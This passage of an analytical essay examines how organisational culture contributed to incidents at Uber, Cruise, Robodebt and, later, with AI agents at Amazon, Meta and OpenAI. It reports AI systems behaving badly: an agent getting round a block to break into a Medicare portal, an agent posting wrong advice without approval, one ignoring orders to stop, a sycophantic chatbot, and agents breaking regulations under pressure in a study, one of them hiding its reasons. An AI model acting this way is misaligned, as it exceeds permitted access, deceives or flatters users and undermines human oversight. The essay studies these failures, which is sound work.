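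Uber later set up an independent safety department, put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also let any employee ask for a halt to testing. According to Macrae, operators and other staff previously could not stop tests over a safety concern. Uber improved the software at the same time, and in its own simulation the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Better software alone might therefore have saved Herzberg, but it would not have helped with the next situation the engineers had failed to foresee, and the cars had operators to handle such situations.

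### Cruise: what over 100 employees knew and regulators did not

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, includes timestamped internal messages that show how news of the dragging spread through the company on the morning after the accident. In the messages, "NHTSA" is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, and "DMV" is California's Department of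 Motor Vehicles, which issued Cruise's permit.

| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, tells a channel of 77 employees that the car appears to have moved after the collision |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses it, including legal, communications and government affairs staff |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt |
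| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss correcting the company's public statement and decide not to |
| 9:05 a.m. | Staff prepare to brief NHTSA, and their notes record a deputy general counsel's view that the movement is the "biggest issue candidly" |
| 10:30 a.m. | Wood's video of the accident keeps freezing during the NHTSA briefing, and nobody from Cruise mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | The same thing happens at the DMV briefing |
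| 2:37 p.m. | A paralegal who doesn't know about the dragging files the first written report to NHTSA, which omits it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials see the video without interruption, ask about the dragging and get answers |

Even among those giving the briefings, some knew more than others. The chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, attended the DMV briefing and said he was unaware of the dragging both before and after it. The vice president for global government affairs said she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to the San Francisco mayor's office. Wood, who had raised the alarm at 3:45, took part in all four briefings but never brought it up himself.

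The staff followed what they described as their usual approach of playing the video, letting it "speak for itself" and waiting for questions. They kept to this approach when the connection failed. They sent the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 that afternoon, but the DMV did not receive a copy for another ten days.

The first two written reports left out the dragging for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. The deputy general counsel who had joined the morning's preparations was one of the people responsible for approving the paralegal's first report, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the next report, due within ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the injured woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had heard nothing about her condition.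 The paralegal thought he was answering both questions and reported no updates, and no lawyer reviewed the filing. Cruise described the dragging in its third report, after General Motors pressed it to.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators and a misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public. Executives' messages support the point about mentality. After early news stories wrongly held the Cruise car solely responsible, executives wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning", and they concentrated on proving that the other driver had caused the accident. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after the company knew this was false.

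The review therefore links Cruise's habit of treating outsiders as opponents to its decision to volunteer nothing, which left regulators without the most important fact. The review didn't examine the safety of the cars, so it doesn't show that culture caused the woman's injuries. Culture may still have exposed other people to risk. On 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify grounding them, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The DMV suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

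The poor internet connection explains why officials didn't see the dragging on screen, but not why nobody mentioned it aloud or why the written report left it out. Disorganisation explains more of what happened. Over 200 employees joined the online "war room" at some point, nobody was clearly in charge, and the paralegal wasn't part of the important conversations. But disorganisation can't explain why, at the NHTSA briefing, people who knew about the dragging and had prepared an answer about it stayed silent during the call.

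Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead behind that silence. It noted that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day and discussed the dragging with city officials. Hiding the dragging from one agency while showing it to another would have made little sense. However, some employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed. DMV officials denied that Cruise had shown them the full video. A forensic check of Wood's computer couldn't settle the matter, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators.

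The review is a good record of who knew what and when, but its finding on intent is much weaker evidence. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating Cruise when the review came out, according to Fortune (2024), and most of the leaders it criticised had already left. A company in that position loses less by admitting to a bad culture than by admitting to deception. Cruise repeated the criticism of its leadership and its "us versus them" mentality in its own summary of the review. In November 2024 the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and had agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

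### Robodebt: legal advice that stayed in draft

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the government could demand repayment unless the person proved the government wrong.

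This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. The system would wrongly count $500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a royal commission into the scheme. A royal commission is an official inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify and departments to hand over documents. Holmes published her findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Much of the report concerns what officials did when lawyers questioned averaging:

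| Date | Legal warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal goes ahead, and the version for Cabinet states that it needs no new legislation |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member rules in several cases that averaging alone can't prove a debt | The government doesn't appeal, and the rulings stay unpublished |
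| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends draft advice that the practice is unlawful | The department never asks for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion | In November the government stops raising debts from averaging alone |

Each of the first three responses kept the warning from someone who might have acted on it. Cabinet did not learn that lawyers had doubts. Without an appeal, no higher ruling bound the government or alerted other people with debts. Officials could treat draft advice as if the department had not yet received any. Holmes also found that during a 2017 inquiry, officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

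In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and the scheme's victims. The court said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

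The Robodebt system did the calculation that officials wanted, so a software fault does not explain what went wrong. Staff had used income averaging before 2015, but on a smaller scale and with more checking, such as asking employers for payroll records. The scheme removed much of that checking and shifted the burden of proof to the public.

The government wanted Robodebt because it expected large savings, but that doesn't fully explain why lawyers and senior officials in two departments let it continue for years. They may have been unsure whether it was legal, and they could point to a department lawyer's 2017 advice that averaging could be acceptable as a last resort. But Robodebt used averaging routinely, and officials who were unsure could have asked the Solicitor-General in 2015 instead of 2019.

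Individual misconduct is a more serious alternative explanation to culture, as it is at Cruise. Holmes criticised ministers and officials by name and referred some people to other authorities for possible action. Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme began and later prime minister, rejected her findings against him. Both explanations can be true here. Different people handled the warnings of 2014, 2017 and 2018 but responded in much the same way. A few dishonest individuals could explain one suppressed warning, but several suppressed warnings over four years suggest that staff had learned what their superiors did not want to hear.

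### Culture as one of five sources of risk

The NTSB treated culture as the common source of Uber's other failings. Macrae gives it a smaller role, as one of five sources of risk in autonomous systems. The other four are structural, organisational, technological and epistemic (to do with knowledge). He arrived at the five by coding 48 public reports on the crash, labelling each relevant fact and then grouping the labels until they formed a consistent scheme.

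The facts of the crash can be sorted roughly by the ordinary meaning of these words. The software left emergencies to the operator but alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact, which was a structural weakness. The lack of a safety manager was an organisational weakness, and the software's discarding of Herzberg's earlier positions was a technological one. Supervisors rarely watched the videos, so they did not know how operators behaved, which was an epistemic weakness. Reports that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible suggest a cultural weakness.

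Sorting the facts this way makes it harder to call everything that went wrong "culture". It also suggests different remedies, since a company can fix a system that discards position data without changing anybody's attitudes. The categories still overlap. Supervisors may have skipped the videos because nobody had given them the time, or because nobody thought watching them mattered, and only the second reason is cultural. Macrae built his scheme from a single accident, so it cannot show how often each source matters. He also drew on press reports, including those about pressure on operators, which the NTSB's evidence does not independently confirm.

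### The problem of naming culture after the event

Investigators in all three cases started with a disaster and worked backwards. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, describes the dangers of this approach. The analyst depends on what the official investigators could obtain. People who know how a story ended also tend to exaggerate how much those involved should have foreseen (hindsight bias). They tend to judge a decision by its result (outcome bias), so they may fault a sound decision that turned out badly or approve of a reckless one that turned out well.

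The Tempe crash shows how much can depend on luck. Macrae reports that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to pass safely in front of the car. That takes about half a second at a normal walking pace. If she had set out half a second earlier, Uber would have had the same managers, unwatched videos and missing safety plan, but there would have been no federal investigation, and probably nobody would have written about the company's culture.

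A second difficulty is the lack of comparison cases. Suppose ten companies test self-driving cars and six of them have no safety manager. One of the six has a fatal crash, and investigators list the lack of a safety manager among the causes. They may be right, but the other five had no crash, and the investigators never visited them. Finding out whether a safety manager makes a difference would require comparing the crash rates of companies with and without one over many miles. The only comparison available for Uber is with Cruise, which used two operators per car, and it covers only that practice. Cruise's later history is also a reason not to assume that a company with one good practice has a good culture.

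The explanation can also become circular. If investigators infer a bad culture from poor supervision, they can't then use that culture to explain the poor supervision. They need separate evidence of the culture, such as Uber's neglect of drug testing, though they might never have looked for that evidence if Herzberg had lived.

Documents written before the outcome was known partly answer the charge of hindsight. Lawyers wrote the 2014 legal advice before Robodebt began, and a Cruise employee took down the note calling the dragging the "biggest issue" before the briefing, so in both cases someone recognised the problem at the time. The NTSB cites no comparable warning about operators' phones, although Uber's 18 known violations were close to one. The Uber finding is therefore the most open of the three to the charge, even though it comes from an independent agency with long experience of accidents.

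### Measuring culture before an accident

Researchers in other industries have answered the objection more directly by measuring culture first and counting injuries afterwards. They usually survey staff about "safety climate", the workers' shared view of how much their managers really care about safety. A typical question is whether a supervisor still insists on the safety rules when work falls behind schedule.

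For *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000), the psychologist Dov Zohar asked 53 work groups in one manufacturing company about their supervisors' attention to safety, then recorded minor injuries that needed medical attention over the next five months. Groups that gave their supervisors lower ratings went on to have more injuries, even after he allowed for differences in how risky their jobs were. Because the survey came first, these injuries could not have influenced the answers. Zohar could also compare groups within the same company, whereas accident investigations lack such comparison cases.

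*Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Beus, Payne and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies. It found that safety climate did predict later injuries, but past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate more strongly. People who have seen colleagues get hurt naturally conclude that management doesn't care much about safety, so some of the link between a bad climate and accidents exists because accidents worsen the climate. The link was also weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so an old survey may be of little use for judging present conditions.

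These studies mostly concern frequent, minor injuries among people doing physical work. Rare disasters are harder to predict, because a company may go for years without one whatever its culture. Uber's managers could nevertheless have measured some of the relevant habits before March 2018 by counting how many hours of operator video a supervisor watched each month and how many phone violations a random sample turned up. An Australian minister could have asked for a list of all legal advice that had stayed in draft for more than three months. These checks don't require judging anyone's values, and the results would have been available while there was still time to act.

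A company that wants to use such measures has to start surveying its staff before it has an incident. The finding of Beus and colleagues suggests that a first survey taken afterwards will partly measure how staff reacted to the incident.

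## What incidents with AI agents show about culture

Incidents with AI agents are so recent that few have been investigated as thoroughly as Uber's crash and Robodebt. Outsiders know about these incidents mostly from leaked messages, company statements and, in one Australian case, documents tabled in parliament. Such evidence can often establish what people did, but it is weaker on why they did it, which is what a claim about culture depends on.

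Four cases from 2025 and 2026 each point to a habit that may lead to incidents. Amazon engineers seem to have used AI coding tools before the company had settled on safeguards. A Meta employee followed unchecked advice from an agent. OpenAI released a chatbot update despite its testers' doubts, and a year later it took weeks to tell the Australian government about a break-in.

### Amazon: new tools before the safeguards

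In early March 2026 Amazon's website and shopping app were down for nearly six hours, and customers couldn't complete purchases or check prices. Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous software deployment, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times report. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting to examine this and other recent failures.

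The briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes another line, which attributes the incidents to new uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". That line is the best evidence that the problem was partly cultural, because it suggests that engineers were relying on these tools before the company had decided how to use them safely.

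Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was routine, that only one of the incidents discussed there was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon said an engineer in that one incident had acted on inaccurate information. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since a change that an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI tool for advice is "AI-assisted" but contains no AI-written code. This less easily explains why one account describes a "trend" and the other a single incident.

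Amazon had given a similar explanation for earlier disruptions at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that AWS had a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after the company's coding tool Kiro deleted and recreated an entire coding environment. According to the software vendor Tessl, Amazon called the AWS disruptions "user error, not AI error" and said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. ThreatCluster's *Amazon Faces Outages Linked to AI-Generated Code Changes* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, adds that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

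Even if Amazon is right that the cause was user error, that doesn't rule out a cultural cause. Somebody decided how much access engineers and their tools would have, and whether a second person had to approve a deletion. The investigators of Uber's crash likewise looked at the role of the operator's managers as well as her inattention.

It is unclear how Amazon responded. According to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change, but Amazon told Fortune that they don't need this approval. The rule may have applied only to some teams, or Amazon may have dropped it. Such a rule could also overload the reviewers. If a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day.

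The claim that Amazon's managers pushed engineers to adopt AI too fast needs more direct evidence, such as a usage target and signs that people skipped checks to meet it. The quoted parts of the note contain no target. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Tessl reports that engineers were among the groups heavily affected. Having fewer people to check changes could cause outages even without pressure to use AI. A clearer example of such pressure is the software company whose technology chief told staff to use AI to double their pull requests. Human review then fell behind.

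The note is more credible than a press release because managers wrote it for their own engineers. But only short quotations from it are public, and Amazon disputes what they imply. The note supports the claim that safeguards lagged behind use, but does not show whether pressure from managers was the reason.

### Meta: advice that nobody checked

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they had no permission to view. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

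Futurism took these details from reports by The Information and The Verge, which drew on internal messages and an incident report. Meta accepted the basic sequence of events but blamed an employee. Its spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson also said that a footer identified the agent as a bot, that the employee knew it was one, and that the employee could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

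This defence treats posting an answer as harmless, but posting removed the human check. If the agent had sent its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, that engineer could have read it before anyone else saw it. On a forum where colleagues normally help each other, readers may assume that whoever ran the agent has looked at the answer. They can learn from a footer that a bot wrote it, but not whether an expert has read it.

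In this incident, as in the one Amazon acknowledged, a person acted on wrong information. A company that records only what its agents change directly would miss such incidents, because the agent only influenced an employee. To find them, investigators have to ask where the employee got the information.

There are plausible explanations other than culture. The employee may have lacked the knowledge to spot the error. A technical rule, such as requiring a second approval before anyone widens access to user data, might also have prevented the incident. And one event can't show that a habit exists. Futurism mentions that a month earlier, Meta's director of AI safety, Summer Yue, had let an agent control her personal computer, and that it nearly wiped her email inbox while ignoring her orders to stop. That was her own experiment, so it is weak evidence of how Meta's engineers work.

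The evidence about what happened is therefore fairly good, since the leaks and the company agree, but the evidence about the cause is poor. Meta could find out whether its staff trust agents too readily by sampling the agents' forum answers and counting those that people acted on before anyone with relevant expertise had replied.

### OpenAI: testers' doubts against good figures

The third case involves a chatbot, not an agent, but it is useful because OpenAI described its decision in unusual detail. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem within three days, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

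OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. Before a release, the company runs automated tests, safety tests that can block a launch, and a trial with a small group of users. Experts also spend time talking to the model, which staff call a "vibe check". This time the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the update, but some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the figures over the experts' impression, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

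The favourable figures were less independent than they seemed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well. That left the experts as the only reviewers likely to notice a problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the test and trial results ahead of the experts' judgement.

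A habit of preferring numbers to judgement is one explanation, and a missing test is another. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for it. The experts did not name the problem either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A comment that a model feels slightly off gives a decision-maker little to weigh against positive results from thousands of measurements.

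Hindsight also makes the doubts look more important than they may have seemed at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, and it doesn't say whether experts had similar doubts about the others. Ignoring the experts was a much worse mistake if this was the first time they had doubts than if they had them about every update, because routine doubts would have carried little information. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the experts' comments on earlier releases.

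The review is fairly credible about the experts' doubts because it admits a mistake. But it doesn't say how many experts objected, who made the decision, or whether anyone argued for a delay. Unlike the reviewers who approved Meta's content standards, at least some people here noticed something wrong, but their view carried too little weight in the process.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal: reporting late

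In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching public spending on medicines. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When it was blocked from certain information there, it gained access anyway. Ministers called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, because the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

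In OpenAI's Medicare breach, the delay caused more concern than the data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
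| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in after a review of billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
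| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

The first 54 days probably reflect poor monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't report a break-in it hadn't found. The next 29 days are more relevant to culture, because its security staff knew by then. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled from other outlets' reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September, about a week before the email. The article doesn't make clear whether Altman knew about the break-in at the time.

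OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. By Kwon's account, staff weren't hiding the break-in but didn't think a technical matter required an urgent call to a minister.

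Another episode supports that account. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed this publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the posts similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The email to Services Australia came five days after the admission, but these accounts do not show that one led to the other.

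OpenAI moved faster after its agents attacked Hugging Face. By its own account, it publicly disclosed the attack the day after the two companies began working together to understand it. That attack was more serious than the Medicare break-in, and Hugging Face had already announced a break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in. OpenAI may report quickly only when others will find out anyway, or it may sensibly deal with the worst incident first. Two cases aren't enough to tell which.

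The Australian side was also slow. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's systems had not detected the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered an investigation into why. OpenAI made a slow response more likely by writing to a public inbox, but the agency was responsible for how often it read that inbox and whom it told.

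The evidence here is better than in the other three cases. Official documents written at the time establish the dates, and an executive answered questions about them in public. The main evidence for OpenAI's reasons for the 29 days is still Kwon's testimony. The government commissioned a rapid review that may contain an independent explanation, but has published only the review's 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* says Albanese suggested the rest was withheld for national security reasons.

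The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes the reporting duty as mandatory, while Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says the review asked the government only to consider making it mandatory. According to Xinhua, Albanese went further than the review and said new standards would require AI companies to notify the government rapidly. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027. Police have not opened an investigation, because nobody has formally reported a crime.

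### How workplace pressure reaches an agent

Culture may have influenced what people did in these four incidents. Agents also read what people write, including their deadlines and budgets, so a manager's message that can push an employee to break a rule might push an agent to break it too.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in August 2026 with twelve language models. Each played a purchasing assistant called Penny in a company's simulated chat workspace. Penny had to choose one of five vendors to buy toner cartridges from. For purchases above $1,000, a state regulation required the vendor to hold an environmental certificate. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, but it had no certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and took a week. Penny's instructions also told it to care about cost and delivery time,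 so obeying the regulation conflicted with those goals.

The researchers first varied the wording of the rule and the penalty for breaking it, repeating each combination 25 times. One wording commanded the company to use certified vendors, another announced that a regulation existed, and a third said that certification was optional. Across these tests, the models complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the rule was a command with no mention of a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

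A small penalty could make things worse. The certified vendor cost $2,400 more, the same amount as the small fine, and an audit was described as unlikely. If the chance of an audit were 10%, breaking the rule would save $2,400 and cost an average of $240 in fines. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where a fine for late pick-ups led more parents to come late because they treated it as a price.

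| What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|
| A small, unlikely fine for breaking the firm command | Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34%, but five models stayed at 100% |
| A manager's permission to use any vendor | Compliance was zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty |
| A board policy of putting cost first | Five models complied 0% to 4% of the time, whatever the fine |
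| News that another company had paid a fine | Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8% to 92%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 12% to 80% |
| News that another company had escaped an audit | Two models fell clearly, by 41 and 28 points |
| An employee's urgent deadline, with a small fine | All twelve models complied 9% of the time or less |

The paper's introduction says that penalties substantially reduced compliance in every model, but the first row contradicts this. The deadline result needs care for Grok 4.1 Fast, which complied only 8% of the time under the same wording and fine before anyone mentioned a deadline, so its compliance had almost no room to fall. The result is more striking for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose compliance fell from at least 84% to 9%.

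An extra instruction to follow all laws "regardless of user request" helped some models much more than others. Averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees, including deadlines, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance by 76 percentage points and GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. When employees cited deadlines, the instruction brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100% compliance, while the other models complied between 0% and 45% of the time. The researchers conclude that companies should send rushed requests to a person instead of relying on instructions.

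The agents rarely hid what they were doing. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its explanation and recommended the forbidden vendor anyway. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, by contrast, GPT-4 worked as a trading agent under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasons. A purchasing manager who read Penny's explanations would usually have enough information to stop the order. However, the share of violations in which the explanation didn't mention the regulation varied between models, and it was highest for two of the most obedient ones.

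This is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the four incidents, because the researchers changed one message at a time and kept everything else the same. How well it applies to a real company is less certain. With 25 trials per combination, a single percentage may be off by about ten points. Ten of the twelve models have freely available weights, and none is an Anthropic model or an OpenAI flagship model. Most of the pressure tests also used the neutral wording, which, as the paper quotes it, announces a regulation without explaining what it requires, so some models may have misunderstood the rule rather than disregarded it.

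The experiment still gives companies a reason to treat routine messages as a safety matter. A board that sets a cost target may intend it as one goal among several, but some agents will treat it as permission to ignore the law. An employee might call Legal before acting on such a target, but Penny answered immediately.

### Practices meant to change culture

Companies that want to change these habits commonly collect reports of near misses, review incidents without blame, protect staff who speak up, and give people the power to halt a release. Each practice addresses a different reason why warnings fail, so a company has to know which reason applies.

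A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Meta's incident may have been one, if the company is right that nobody misused the data. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose one in 50 pieces of wrong advice from an agent leads to a serious exposure of data. For each serious exposure, a company that also records near misses could have 50 events to learn from instead of one. But someone with authority has to understand what the reports mean, as the missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face showed.

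In a review without blame, investigators ask what made a mistake easy to make and don't punish the person who made it, so that people will describe what happened honestly. In their public statements, however, Meta and Amazon both attributed incidents to an employee or a user. An engineer who reads that a colleague should have "known better" may hesitate to report the next mistake. The companies' internal reviews may have been fairer than their press statements, which also defend the product.

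This approach might excuse people who deserve blame. The Robodebt commission had good reason to name officials, because some had misled an investigator. A company can protect staff who promptly report an honest mistake, but not those who hide one. Australia's government seems to be considering a similar arrangement for companies. According to HeadTopics, companies that report incidents in time can expect some protection from penalties, although the government has not yet set the deadline.

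Protecting staff from retaliation helps when people are afraid to speak. Nothing in OpenAI's review suggests that fear was the problem with GPT-4o, since the experts voiced their doubts and managers heard them. If Kwon's explanation is right, protection would not have shortened the Medicare delay either, because staff who consider a break-in a technical matter have no reason to go over their manager's head. In those cases a rule would help more, such as one requiring a call to the affected organisation within two days of discovering a break-in, even if staff consider it unimportant.

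The power to halt a release is most useful when there is a rule for what justifies using it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give expert testing more weight and to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even on the basis of impressions and even if trial users liked the model. The company didn't say whose impressions would be enough, and the commitment to block applied only to launches, not to tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Uber's remedy after its crash was broader because it let any employee ask for a halt.

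Measured effects on AI work are harder to find than promises. The accounts of these four incidents include one figure that comes close. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a different break-in within 48 hours, compared with at least 29 days for Medicare. But this compares only two cases, and several things had changed between them. OpenAI now monitored its agents in real time, had a new policy of notifying people before it fully understood an incident, and was days away from a public hearing in Sydney. A better test would be how fast it reports a minor incident when it is not under parliamentary scrutiny.

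Okamoto and colleagues measured how agents respond when an employee asks "can you double-check that?" Agents that had chosen a certified vendor kept to their choice 80% to 100% of the time, and those that had chosen a forbidden one often corrected themselves. GLM 4.7 Flash was an exception, since it tended to abandon correct choices but stuck with forbidden ones. Asking takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the habits of the people around the agent, and employees under a deadline still have to be willing to ask.

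Companies could measure their own habits just as directly. They could record how many days pass between discovering an incident and telling those affected, and how often somebody asked for a halt and got one. They could also list every doubt testers raised before a launch and later check which proved right. Counting near-miss reports is less reliable, because a rise can mean that more is going wrong or that staff have become more willing to report it. A company can avoid this problem by planting a harmless fictional warning and timing its progress. If Services Australia had sent a test message to its own public inbox in August, it might have learned that an urgent warning could take nine days to reach the prime minister's office.
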